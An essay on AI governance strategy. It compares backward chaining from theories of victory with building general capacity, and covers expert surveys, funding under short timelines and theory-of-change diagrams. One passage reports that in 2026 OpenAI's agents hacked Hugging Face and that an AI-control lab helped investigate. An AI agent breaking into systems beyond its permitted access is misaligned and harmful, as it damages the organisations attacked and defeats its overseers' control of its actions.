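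Stein-Perlman begins with a scenario in which the future goes well, looks for the necessary and sufficient conditions of its going well, and then asks how to bring them about. In one version, victory means that people build powerful AI systems that are aligned, meaning that the systems do what their designers want. Aligning a system may cost extra money or time, or make it less useful. This extra cost is the alignment tax, and developers will pay it only up to some limit. The condition for victory is then:

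the tax developers are willing to pay > the alignment tax

Suppose the aligned version of a system costs 30 per cent more and its developer will pay at most 10 per cent more. Researchers could find a method that adds only 9 per cent, regulation could make the developer willing to pay 31 per cent, or smaller changes in both could close the gap. Working back one step from the goal therefore gives two intermediate goals, reducing the cost of alignment and increasing developers' willingness to pay for it, and quite different people are needed for each.

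The inequality has to hold for every developer that could build a dangerous system, which is a demanding condition. It also assumes that alignment is achievable with enough money and time. If nobody knows how to align a system, however much money and time they spend, the tax is effectively infinite, and the only way to avoid the danger is not to build the system.

People who expect this tend to favour a halt, which is the theory of victory in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda. Others put their hopes in a few responsible actors. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, recalls two success stories he wrote in which a leading AI company and an organisation that sets standards and monitors AI make many good choices. Defensive acceleration aims to keep defensive uses of AI ahead of offensive ones.

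The table shows intermediate goals a step or two back from each theory's end goal, and what each theory implies about one policy, a strict legal limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The intermediate goals are inferred from the three theories, not taken from their supporters' own lists.

| Theory of victory | What must be true first | Intermediate goals | Value of a strict limit on computing power |
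|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | Governments can detect and stop dangerous projects everywhere | Track advanced chips, negotiate a treaty, find ways to verify it | High, since it does much of the work of a halt |
| **Careful leader and monitor** | The leading company can afford to be cautious, and other developers obey the monitor | Build reliable tests, protect models from theft, set up a trusted standards body | Uncertain, since it slows careless rivals but may cost the leader its lead |
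| **Defensive acceleration** | Defenders have good tools before attackers do | Fund defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, give defenders early access to models | Possibly negative, since it may delay the defensive tools too |

A funder who cannot choose between the theories can still support better tests of what AI systems can do. Treaty inspectors and the monitor would need them, and defenders would want to know what attackers will soon be able to do. Tracking chips clearly helps with the first theory and probably with the second. But nobody can sensibly campaign for the limit on computing power without some idea of the future they are aiming for, and this is the best argument for starting from a theory of victory.

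Karnofsky also gives a reason to be careful with the word "necessary". He thinks there is a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the communities and research fields focused on misaligned AI hardly grow. A company founder knows that her company will not exist unless she takes certain steps. If Karnofsky is right, people working on AI risk are instead trying to improve the odds of something that might happen without them, and a condition that is essential in one success story may be missing from another.

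### Stories specific enough to criticise

Most people in the field don't spend an ordinary working day choosing between theories of victory. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* opens with its writer, who wants to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone, spending the day filling in a security form for the Australian government. The post recommends having at least one concrete story that connects the work to the goal.

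The writer sees two ways to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from wiping out humanity: make people more likely to build it safely, or make them less likely to build it unsafely. They reject any plan unlikely to help with at least one of these, which eliminates bad plans before anyone spends time on the details.

One of the post's examples is a job testing whether a company's models could help someone cause a biological disaster. The job has to help by preventing unsafe development, because tests do not make a model safer by themselves. That requires someone to face an important decision about regulation, or about whether to train or release a model. An AI company is more likely to listen to its own testers than to outsiders, so the tester should work inside one. The company must also take biological risk seriously enough to hold back a model,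 and the tester's particular test must affect that decision.

The writer thinks the biggest assumption is that the company would slow down or add protections because of its testers' results. Anyone who doubts this should see much less value in the job. A tester who accepts it needs to recheck only the last two steps for each new test and can revisit the earlier ones less often.

Such a story will almost certainly not come true in every detail, since even six fairly likely steps multiply to a low probability. The post acknowledges this, and does not mean the story as a forecast. The story gives critics something specific to criticize, and trying to write one shows when a person cannot imagine even one way for the work to succeed. Nobody has to commit to the story, which partly answers the objection that long-range backward planning is like choosing your checkmate before the first move.

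The alignment researcher John Wentworth reasons similarly about policy in *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (johnswentworth, 2023). He expected that when a safety test raised a red flag, a major AI company would hold some meetings, adjust the model until the flag went away, and release it anyway. He thought companies lacked an internal process that could stop a profitable release, and that they would build one after losing enough expensive lawsuits over harm done by their AI. Working backwards from there, he arrived at an organisation people could set up now to find those with claims against AI companies and provide them with lawyers.

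Some of the cases Wentworth suggested drew strong objections. He proposed suing AI companies on behalf of firms whose employees had used language models to fake reports, and a commenter compared this to holding Adobe responsible when children use Photoshop to make fake driving licences. Another comment under his post described a broader pattern in which people choose an outcome and then propose a policy that will not produce it and will predictably do harm. Backward chaining is supposed to prevent this, but it can do so only if the planner knows enough about each link. Wentworth admitted that he did not know enough about this area of law to identify the key questions.

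### Can a survey find the right goals?

A funder could ask the people who know the field best to identify intermediate goals, instead of working them out from scratch. Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) to help with the lack of strategic clarity that Muehlhauser had described. In October and November 2022, the think tank sent the survey to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied.

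The survey asked for each respondent's theory of victory. It then listed 53 possible intermediate goals and asked how they would feel about funding going to each. Respondents could suggest other goals, and gave their views on how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is and when transformative AI will arrive. The survey used "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines", a goal from global health, to show how specific an intermediate goal should be.

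The public announcement contains no results. At first, readers had to request access to a summary. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, but it still expects readers to follow its policy limiting how they share the contents, including the ratings of the 53 goals.

A survey like this can show which goals people in the field support and where they disagree, as long as readers look beyond the averages. Suppose respondents rate goals from −3 to +3. A goal that everyone rates +1 has the same average as a goal that two-thirds rate +3 and the rest rate −3. Everyone mildly supports the first goal, but a third of respondents think the second would do serious harm, and a funder would want to know why before funding it.

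The question about funding also combines several judgments. Respondents might support a goal only weakly because they think it is useless, that money would not help, or that somebody else already pays for it. Even unanimous support would not prove that reaching the goal makes a catastrophe less likely, because the respondents may have read the same few papers and share the same mistake.

Another expert survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, has public results but a different limitation. The Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what those companies should do. Fifty-one experts replied, and on average they agreed with every statement. The results are useful to someone drafting an industry standard, who needs to know what the companies and their critics might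 both accept, but much less useful to someone who has the time and money for only three of the 50 practices and must choose which to work on.

Wentworth told a commenter that research into intermediate goals could be valuable but should not take the form of a survey. He wanted people to reason carefully backwards from end goals such as not dying to AI, look for the main barriers, have others attack their ideas, and gather information about the available options. The main purpose would be to discover good goals that nobody had thought of. He agreed that surveys are useful for showing everyone what everyone else thinks.

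Wentworth's objection is strongest against the list of 53 goals, since people can only rate what is on it. It is weaker against the survey as a whole, which also invited new suggestions, so a respondent who had done the thinking he wants could have written down the result. The survey also asked for theories of victory, so an analyst could in principle check whether people who favour a halt support the goals that a halt would require.

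Both methods need repeating as the world changes. According to a co-author's later comment on the announcement, the survey was done before ChatGPT and other events opened new opportunities for policy, so readers might notice odd omissions. A theory of victory from 2022 could be out of date for the same reason.

### Fake backward chaining

Some supporters of backward chaining warn about fake backward chaining, in which someone chooses a project first, thinks of a way it could do good, and then presents the reasoning as if it had started from the goal.

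For example, suppose a researcher enjoys studying how much computing power AI models use and wants to write a report on where the law should set a threshold. She argues that humanity avoids extinction if there is a treaty, that a treaty needs a threshold, that diplomats need evidence to choose one, and that her report will supply the evidence. This looks like working backwards from the goal, but she never asked whether diplomats lack evidence or simply don't want to negotiate. If they don't want to negotiate, working backwards would have led her to look for what might change their minds, and perhaps to drop the report.

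Reasoning forwards from the report is fine if she says that she is doing so. If she calls it a backward chain, she implies that she compared the report with other ways of reaching the goal, and a funder may trust her reasoning more than it deserves.

The fake version can also be harder to spot. Someone may genuinely start from the goal but rely on a condition she knows is false. Her chain might include the step "a senator introduces the bill" when every sympathetic senator has already turned her down. The bad step is easy to miss when the other steps are reasonable.

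Pointing out a broken link in someone's plan is a good way to tell whether she is honestly trying to reach the goal or defending a project she has already chosen. If she is trying to reach the goal, she should be pleased to hear of an easier route, even if she plans badly. If she is defending the project, she is more likely to get annoyed, or to agree politely and change nothing. This test is imperfect, since she may have ignored the criticism because it was wrong.

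Someone who works backwards from a goal can also check whether the reasoning changed her plans. If she can name a project she liked but gave up because it did not lead to the goal, she was probably doing more than justifying a decision she had already made. She can also give a colleague the goal without mentioning her project, and see whether his reasoning back from it leads anywhere near her project. He may well find a different good route, but she should worry if her project seems irrelevant to every route he can think of.

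Pressure to plan backwards can make the problem worse. Someone who follows her curiosity without a plan keeps learning things that may improve a later plan. If her manager demands a theory of change and she invents one, she has a reason to ignore evidence against it. In a LessWrong discussion, Dmitry Vaintrob agrees that it is suspicious when people are bad at backward chaining but think they are good at it, or have jobs that demand more of it than they can manage. But he thinks the more obvious lesson is to avoid situations where a complicated plan has to work the first time, and he objects to the conclusion that alignment researchers should above all try harder at backward chaining.

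Plans for the distant future are easier to fake because nobody will be around to check the last step. In *Eli's shortform feed*, Eli suspects that many people who seem to be working towards long-term goals, including effective altruists, use those goals to avoid being held accountable now. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* guards against this with an exercise that can fail. When you try to explain how your work leads to a better future, you may find that it doesn't, and then have to decide whether to do something else.

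## The case for working forwards from the present

Even an honest and careful planner can work backwards from the wrong goal. People who prefer to work forwards think this usually happens when the goal is decades away. They would rather build generalised advantage, which means resources such as skills, people, trust and knowledge that help in many possible futures, and commit to a specific path once they know more about it.

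They accept working backwards over a few steps, such as deciding which figures a presentation needs and then getting them, but they object when the chain of steps extends further than anyone can foresee.

### Chess and the decisive battle

The usual illustration is chess, where good players spend the opening and middle of the game collecting advantages that would help in almost any ending, such as extra pieces or a safer king. They plan for a particular checkmate only when they are far enough ahead. It would make no sense to decide at the start to win with a king and rook against a lone king on the left edge of the board, because the other player would wreck the plan within a few moves.

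In AI governance, the equivalent of an extra chess piece might be a civil servant who understands machine learning and has the trust of ministers. She would be useful whether the big decision turned out to concern a treaty, an accident or a company merger.

But chess players know what counts as an advantage only because people have played so many games to the end. Two knights are usually counted as six points and a rook as five, but a king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king, while a king and two knights cannot. A player who has studied endings knows when the usual count is misleading. Nobody has seen how AI governance turns out, so nobody knows which of its resources are worth less than they seem.

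Japan's preparations for the Second World War show the danger of planning from one imagined ending. The Imperial Japanese Navy expected one great fleet battle to decide a war with the United States, as the Battle of Tsushima had decided the war with Russia in 1905. Its strategists worked backwards from that battle to decide even which types of ship to build. They used submarines mainly to weaken the American fleet beforehand, so they neglected attacks on American merchant ships and protected their own badly. The US Navy began with similar ideas, but its losses at Pearl Harbor forced it to improvise. It advanced from island to island, gaining small advantages, and did not rely on any particular battle until circumstances favoured one.

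This is weak evidence about planning, because American industry was so much stronger that the United States might have won either way. Given that imbalance, a decisive battle may even have been Japan's best chance. The navy's critics can also blame the number of endings it considered rather than the direction of its reasoning. Officers who had listed every way to lose the war would probably have thought of losing their merchant ships. A forward planner can be just as narrow, for instance by building up air power and forgetting about the sea. (How many endings and routes there are to consider also matters, and chess has far more than most policy problems.)

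That reply is right about the navy, but the forward planner still has a good point. Nobody can be sure that a list of endings is complete, and a country that has built its ships for one ending cannot easily prepare for another. Generalised advantage gives some protection if the list turns out to be wrong.

This insurance works only as well as the planner can judge what will be useful. North Vietnam and its allies lost the Tet Offensive of 1968 militarily, and anyone who considered only troops and territory would have advised against it. But it helped them win the war by demoralising the American public. If American planners had worked backwards from defeat, they might have noticed that losing public support was one of the few ways they could still lose the war. Intuitions about what is useful are probably least reliable for technologies that nobody has built yet. For example, knowing how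 to build very capable AI seems useful to almost anyone who wants to influence the technology, but spreading that knowledge may bring the danger sooner.

### Assets for later decisions

Dafoe made the most developed case for working forwards in AI governance. In 2020 he predicted that any attempt to plan the international control of AI many years ahead was almost guaranteed to fail. He still thought people should try, because what they learned would be useful when the time came.

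In his theory of impact, researchers first build assets, and later somebody uses them to make an important decision well. That person might be a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or an AI researcher. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared sense of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers heard.

Dafoe contrasts two views of which assets matter. On one of them, the product model, research is valuable mainly because it answers a specific question. Research on COVID-19 vaccines fits this model well, since everyone knew in advance what a usable vaccine would be for. The model fails when the question changes before anyone needs the answer. A detailed report on how two governments could inspect each other's data centres would be of little use if the crucial decision fell to one company's board.

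On the field-building model, research is valuable mainly for its effects on researchers and their field. Researchers learn about the subject, meet each other and gain authority, and senior researchers find out which newcomers are good. Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the research product. For technical AI safety, he thought the product accounted for a larger share of the value, though still less than half. He gave no calculation for either estimate.

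Even under the field-building model, most researchers should still concentrate on producing good research, as Dafoe acknowledged, because that is how they gain expertise and authority. Governments similarly award basic science grants for the quality of the research, but justify the spending partly by the trained people and new companies it produces. The model fails if the researchers leave, if prestige goes to people with poor judgement, or if decision-makers never ask the researchers for advice.

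Dafoe also wanted the field to be a metropolis, densely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an island, because he was uncertain where the danger would come from. If one company suddenly builds a system far more capable than people, it matters most to have helped that company become careful and competent. If AI instead causes harm by unsettling nuclear deterrence or strengthening authoritarian governments, far more institutions matter. In a well-connected field, someone will already know the right expert when an unexpected problem arises.

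A metropolis risks spreading a small number of people too thinly. Dafoe accepted that a broad portfolio makes it harder to set priorities, since a planner who gives some weight to nearly every subject has to compare them all. One reader asked what preventing a secret government project to build superintelligence has in common with protecting equality as ordinary AI spreads. The reply was that people did not yet know which problems were most pressing and could specialise once they did. That answer is reasonable for a new field but becomes less reasonable every year.

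Dafoe's main historical example is the attempt to control nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need to control them. In 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details that Wells could not have known, including bargaining over Eastern Europe and the characters of a few officials. Robert Oppenheimer and other technical experts made possible the most serious American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost blocked the proposal. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly.

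Dafoe concludes that a field needs adaptable experts of many kinds whom powerful people trust. The example supports his view that no one could have planned much in 1913. But Wells's sketch was itself a product, and it was useful thirty years later. The experts of 1946 had more knowledge and better access than most AI researchers can expect, and they still did not get international control, so capacity may have been necessary but was far from enough.

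Dafoe expected the product model to fit better as particular problems became clear, urgent and in need of a written solution, and some problems now fit that description. For example, an official deciding what companies must report under an existing law needs a workable standard more than she needs a larger network of thoughtful researchers.

### Preparing to be useful

Muehlhauser turned the same idea into career advice. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he wrote that while strategic clarity was lacking, people should choose projects and jobs partly for what they would learn about themselves and for the skills and career capital they would gain. One good option was to earn credibility over many years of dedicated service, so that they could help governments and companies adopt good policies once it became clearer which ones were good.

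He suggested preparing for an "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years in which people might make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last between two and fifteen years. He expected many of the key decisions to fall to technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, to AI companies with enormous computing resources, and perhaps to a few chipmakers.

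This advice also involves some working backwards. To identify promising jobs, Muehlhauser had to reason back from the crucial decisions to the people likely to make them. He left open what those people should decide, so a young economist who follows his advice knows roughly where she should be working by 2030, but not what she will argue for there.

Muehlhauser thought that people in responsible jobs learn what incentives and constraints officials face, which makes them better at judging intermediate goals. He usually recommended getting this kind of experience, ideally in both a government and a leading AI company, before doing strategic research. Several people, himself included, had already spent years on that research without making it much clearer which goals to pursue.

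Maas asks whether strategic clarity is what the field needs most. If groups with conflicting plans can do well, as he suggests, people could stop waiting for agreement and build things that several groups can use, such as better tests of AI systems. But groups can also build capacity that works against each other. If one group trains advisers who press for faster AI development and another trains advisers who press for a halt, much of their influence would cancel out. Without a clear account of the world, a group also cannot tell whether its advisers' influence will help.

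### Planners and Hayekians

Some people go further and doubt that anyone should aim directly at improving the world. In *Can we intentionally improve the world?*, the writer Julia Galef calls them Hayekians, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. She contrasts them with Planners, who pick out the most important problems and work out how to make progress on them. Hayekians think people should pursue projects they find interesting and watch for opportunities to do good along the way.

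Planners can point to large successes that people intended. Governments and charities paid for vaccination campaigns that eliminated polio from entire countries. The Rockefeller Foundation set out to improve wheat production in Mexico, and Norman Borlaug, a biologist on the project, developed a strain that Galef credits with saving over a billion people from starvation.

Hayekians answer that most plans to improve the world have failed, some catastrophically, and that most progress came from luck and people pursuing their own ends. Their best argument is that if everyone had to justify a project's social value in advance, people would try only what looks valuable given their present beliefs and would miss some of the best projects.

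The failure rate of plans proves less than it seems to, because most unplanned projects do nothing for the world either. The argument about exploration is better, but it relies on quick feedback, which AI governance lacks. A firm in Hayek's economy soon learns from its profits and losses whether an experiment worked, while a researcher who follows her curiosity about AI policy may wait twenty years to find out. An economy also survives when firms fail, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that caused human extinction.

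Bell Laboratories, which produced the transistor and information theory, doesn't clearly belong to either side. AT&T, the telephone company, funded it to get valuable inventions but gave its researchers unusual freedom to explore. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, began its work on AI safety in a similar way: it had a goal, and the people it funded were free to look for ways to reach it. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it mostly funded talent pipelines and new research centres at first, and gave them a lot of flexibility.

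The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt described a related way of working in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation (*Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence*). People sometimes plan how to bring about a particular change, but at other times they provide information because they can see it would be useful in some setting, without knowing who will use it or how. Someone who publicly corrects a mistake, for example, trusts that the correction will do some good because enough people respond to reasonable arguments.

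How well the approach works depends on whether that trust is justified. A careful public record of accidents involving AI could help regulators, journalists and engineers whom its compiler will never meet, but an equally careful list of ways to make AI systems misbehave would reach some people its compiler would not want to help. Cotton-Barratt had guesses about which way of working suited many particular cases, but no general rule he could pass on.

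He also worried that people would use the idea as an excuse to carry on as before. He wanted them to practise strategic planning even when they knew too little to act on their plans. Someone who never guesses what a good plan would be is unlikely to notice when it is time to carry one out.

### When building capacity becomes an excuse

Suppose a charity trains young people for government jobs. If they get influential posts, the charity says its plan is working. If they don't, it says they are still building credibility. If an important AI law passes without input from any of them, it says they were preparing for a more important one. No result could count against this plan, so nobody can learn from it.

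The charity could fix this without predicting the future in detail. It could name the kinds of decision it wants to influence and say that it expects at least five of its fifty trainees to be working within four years in offices that make those decisions. It could then ask those offices whether the trainees had changed anything. It should also say when it would stop recruiting and start using the people it has, because recruiting alone won't achieve its goal.

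Asya Bergal, who works on capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, presents evidence for the first half of the causal chain in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). In 2023 her team surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to, and asked them to list, unprompted, the four biggest influences on their careers. Of 329 respondents, 60 per cent named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25 per cent.

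80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites this survey to support the claim that AI safety would have grown far less without deliberate effort, though it also attributes some of the growth to the rise of large language models. 80,000 Hours has an interest in the result, since a fifth of the respondents named it as an influence.

The survey is good evidence that these programmes matter to people who end up in or near the field. It cannot show how many people attended the same groups and did no related work afterwards, or how many respondents would have found the field anyway. Julian Hazell, one of Bergal's colleagues, told her that he probably would have found it anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. The survey also covers only careers. To show that capacity-building improves AI governance, someone would have to trace the decisions these people influenced.

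A few cases do reach that far, or nearly. Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab, had developed expertise in controlling AI systems that might not be trustworthy. In 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation. Redwood's earlier funders did not need to foresee that attack for their money to be useful.

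### Capacity in the wrong hands

Skills and influence also help people who want the wrong things or have bad judgement. Bergal acknowledges that capacity-building can misrepresent important ideas, put off people who might have been sympathetic, and empower people who make matters worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor later convicted of fraud, among the substantial harms. She still thinks the good has clearly outweighed the bad.

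A commenter on her post pointed to a much larger potential harm, the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which, loosely speaking, resulted from earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk. He suggested that, counting those companies, capacity-building has probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for speeding up the companies must also credit it for everyone now working on the risks. She thinks that without the movement, the world would have faced the same dangers with less understanding and would not have gained much time.

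Nobody can settle this by observation, because it depends on what would have happened without the movement. Bergal has a stronger argument about the future, which is that AI now attracts so much money and interest for other reasons that one more training programme can hardly speed it up.

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, gives some idea of how many people end up working on AI capabilities instead of safety. One commenter imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS added 500 to each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1, which he considered a clear improvement. Another commenter, who seems to work at MATS, reported that about eight alumni have safety jobs for every one with a capabilities job.

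The imagined example assumes that the ratio is what matters. If the danger depends mainly on how soon very capable AI arrives, 500 more capabilities researchers could do harm even if the ratio improves. Counting researchers by job title may also mislead, since safety research that makes today's models more reliable can help companies build and sell the next ones.

It is more useful to ask where a programme sends people and what their employers will reward. Another commenter on Bergal's post distrusted programmes that send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power. He preferred programmes that send people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately.

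How people gain influence matters too. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of someone who does something underhand to get onto an AI committee. Other members may come to associate concern about AI with untrustworthy people, and the committee may make worse decisions than it would have without that person.

### Short timelines in 2026

A person who invests in capacity gives up useful work now for more of it later, so the investment pays only if there is enough time left. Bergal's basic argument is that persuading one equally talented friend to join the field can almost double the good someone does in a career. The effect of a deadline is easy to calculate. Suppose that the important decisions are *T* years away. A researcher spends *r* years recruiting, and has a probability *p* of adding an equally productive colleague who would not otherwise have joined. The colleague needs another *d* years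 to become useful. Recruiting beats carrying on with her own research if

p × (T − r − d) > r

Suppose she spends three months recruiting, with a one in five chance of success. If a recruit needs a year to become useful, recruiting is better as long as the decisions are more than two and a half years away. If a recruit needs five years, the decisions must be more than six and a half years away. These figures are invented, but they show why the speed of training matters.

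Bergal says that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. She therefore thinks that short timelines weaken the case for working with high-school students, but that most capacity-building still looks very good. But a commenter who expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 guessed that perhaps half of the people who started on AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI systems at AI research. He agreed that this applied much less to policy and communications work.

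In policy work, officials and ministers are slow to trust newcomers. A good graduate may write a useful briefing within months, but the reputation Muehlhauser recommended building takes many years. Someone who took his advice in 2021 may be well placed now, but anyone who starts a ten-year plan in 2026 is betting that the crunch time will come late or last a long time.

Coefficient Giving's recent decisions reflect the change. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It argues that money received today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand. One of its teams now plans specifically for short timelines,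 while the others hedge across several possibilities.

Coefficient Giving has also begun to work backwards more often. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026, and the funder moved staff towards finding and filling critical gaps itself. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from its AI teams, describes how they identify something the field lacks, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies or better technology for verifying agreements, then recruit a founder and help the new organisation start quickly. The teams attribute the shift to shorter timelines and a lack of good applications for this work.

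This resembles a chess player moving from the middlegame to the endgame, except that the funder can start new projects only because people with the right skills already exist. According to the same post, the funder's teams regularly hire fewer people than planned, and money then goes unspent for another year. Bergal's team gave over $150 million for capacity-building in 2025.

Nobody knows how much time is left, so short timelines should not determine everyone's strategy. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighting the good a strategy would do in each scenario by that scenario's probability. For example, a two-year plan might work whether there are two years left or ten, while a ten-year plan would do six times as much good but only if there is time to finish it. The ten-year plan then has the higher expected value if the chance of having ten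 years is more than one in six.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* that transformative AI is likely to disrupt plans that would produce benefits only after it arrives. A commenter on the post thinks that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, and that work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes sooner. On that view, someone who wants to train officials might begin with a three-month course for people who already hold relevant jobs, and add a slower programme for students if she can afford both.

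## What research organisations use the diagrams for, and the objections

A planner can reason backwards from a goal or forwards from her resources without writing anything down. In July 2020, Michael Aird, who had helped draw Convergence Analysis's diagram, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether research organisations should write their reasoning down, and whether they should draw it as a diagram. The people who replied to his post, *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams*, ran such organisations, worked in them or had turned down jobs in them, and they disagreed.

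Aird thought research organisations might need the diagrams more than other charities do. He could guess how a charity that hands out malaria nets expects to do good even if he hadn't seen its plan, but he often got the sense that researchers had no clear idea how their work would lead to anything. By December 2020 he knew of six research organisations with something like a public diagram, up from two in July.

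### What the diagrams are for

A team that draws its theory of change may find that a subject its researchers love has no clear path to any outcome they want. It may also find better questions to study. Someone who believes only that "bioengineering could lead to extinction" can study just the bioengineering. Convergence Analysis's *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe* puts a pandemic and the collapse of civilisation between bioengineering and extinction. A researcher can then ask whether a pandemic would cause a collapse, whether people would recover from a collapse, and whether changing what scientists publish would be easier than stopping the research.

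The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) wants charities and governments to judge their work by how happy and satisfied people say they are. Michael Plant of HLI told Aird that after drawing its diagram, the group surveyed some of the people it hoped to influence. It asked what worried them about using these self-reports and what new information would make them more likely to do so. HLI based its research agenda on the answers.

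Most respondents more or less accepted that a happiness survey measures happiness. Their main objection in principle was to adding up different people's scores. Suppose a cash grant moves one woman from 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale and therapy moves another from 7 to 8. An evaluator who counts these as equal gains assumes that a point means the same to both women. HLI found that academics had paid this problem little attention, so it wrote a working paper on it. Afterwards, HLI was slightly more confident that existing scores can be compared, and considerably more confident that, if the scores can't be compared, researchers could in principle solve the problem.

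The diagram may not deserve all the credit. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Research Agenda 2019* (2019), HLI was already consulting academics and prospective users in October 2019, while it was settling its priorities. A group that exists to get other people to use a measure would probably have asked them about it anyway. Plant made the more modest and believable claim that HLI's plan would have been less thoughtful without the exercise.

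A planner who has written down who must act also knows whom to write for. If the next step is for an official to change a clause in a bill, the official needs two clear pages before the consultation closes, not a journal article eighteen months later. Barry Grimes of HLI said that its theory of change had shaped its choice of audiences, channels, writing style and branding. Even so, HLI admitted in its review of 2020 that projects had grown beyond their original scope, especially when staff were vague about who a report was for. Lukas Gloor, who had worked at a small research organisation, said that researchers often know in theory which format would be best but need a lot of nudging to choose one they enjoy less.

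A diagram can also show that research alone won't be enough. If an outcome depends on particular people reading a report, someone has to get to know those people and go to the conferences they attend. When Convergence Analysis relaunched, it matched three programmes to three elements of its theory of change: scenario research to understand the problem, policy recommendations so that people knew what they could do, and public awareness work to spread the information. A group that had planned only its research questions could easily have left out the public awareness work.

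A longtermist organisation can measure its progress only by intermediate steps. Aird thought the diagram had helped Convergence Analysis find some measurable ones, though he still found the task very difficult. The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) records "wins", occasions when its work changed somebody's decision. For example, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, used HLI's estimate of how doubling a poor person's consumption for a year compares with preventing the death of a young child when choosing between charities. HLI also surveyed its followers, but it put little weight on the 31 replies because many probably came from existing supporters.

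Drawing the diagram can also reveal disagreements among colleagues. Plant found the process painful, but thought that without it each member of the team would have had a different plan in mind. Even the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which had only two staff at the time, found that its diagrams helped the two of them reach a shared understanding.

Finally, donors, job applicants and critics can inspect a published diagram. Aird thought this was useful even when it went badly for the organisation, because people who saw that a plan was misguided could support something better. Another commenter, Ray Taylor, called the diagrams published by Convergence Analysis and HLI weak. He wanted a diagram to show exactly how a single change would come about, and whether the causal chain was too long to be likely to work.

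Aird acknowledged that an organisation could get at least part of each benefit by describing its theory of change in prose. HLI could have run its survey without a diagram. So someone can object to diagrams without objecting to explicit plans, and even people who like explicit plans may doubt that anyone can plan the effects of research.

### Objections to the diagram

Matt Lerner worked on a project with one of the ten largest foundations in America, whose staff turned everything into a logic model or a theory of change diagram. The diagrams helped busy programme officers quickly see how a proposed grant was meant to do good. But Lerner also saw reports with page after page of tiny boxes and arrows, which were too complicated to take in at a glance yet left out important details. He had the impression that staff drew them because management had ordered it, even where they made no sense,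 and that the foundation was spending huge amounts of time on diagrams few people would read.

Lerner still supported the method but suggested using it sparingly, with a limit of perhaps twenty boxes. Aird proposed that managers show staff some good examples and encourage them to try a few diagrams without requiring it, and Lerner agreed. He added that a simple diagram helps people who have good ideas but little confidence in their writing.

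The drawback of the limit is that a planner with forty real conditions has to merge some of them to meet it. She could draw the whole plan in twenty boxes, then make a separate diagram for the step she trusts least. A commenter called ishaan suggested a simpler test than counting boxes, which is that a diagram is useless if it doesn't inform any decision.

Geoff Mulgan, who ran the British innovation foundation Nesta from 2011 to 2019, objects even to the name in Nesta's *What's wrong with theories of change?* A theory is normally general, he points out, like the claim that educating girls lowers the birth rate, whereas a theory of change explains one project. He would also prefer "theories" to "theory", because no single theory explains much in social life, and "for change" to "of change", because the purpose is to guide action. He admits that this is rather pedantic. His colleagues at Nesta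 kept using the phrase after he circulated a critique.

More importantly, Mulgan thinks the usual chain from inputs to outputs to outcomes is too linear for a problem like homelessness, whose causes affect one another. He also thinks it leaves little room for learning, because it doesn't show what the organisation has yet to find out. He would first map the whole system, marking how well people understand each link and who can influence it, and then ask where one organisation fits in.

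NPC's *Theory of Change: responding to 6 common criticisms* (2025) replies that a theory of change can be as messy as it needs to be. NPC, a British charity consultancy that sells help with theories of change, thinks the oversimplification often happens when someone condenses a complex account into a snapshot for outsiders. It recommends using a systems map as well, which concedes much of Mulgan's point. A planner can draw a feedback loop in which AI companies report their accidents, regulators may respond with stricter rules, and companies may then be less willing to report the next accident. But a map with many such loops is hard to read, and the planner can no longer estimate the plan's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain.

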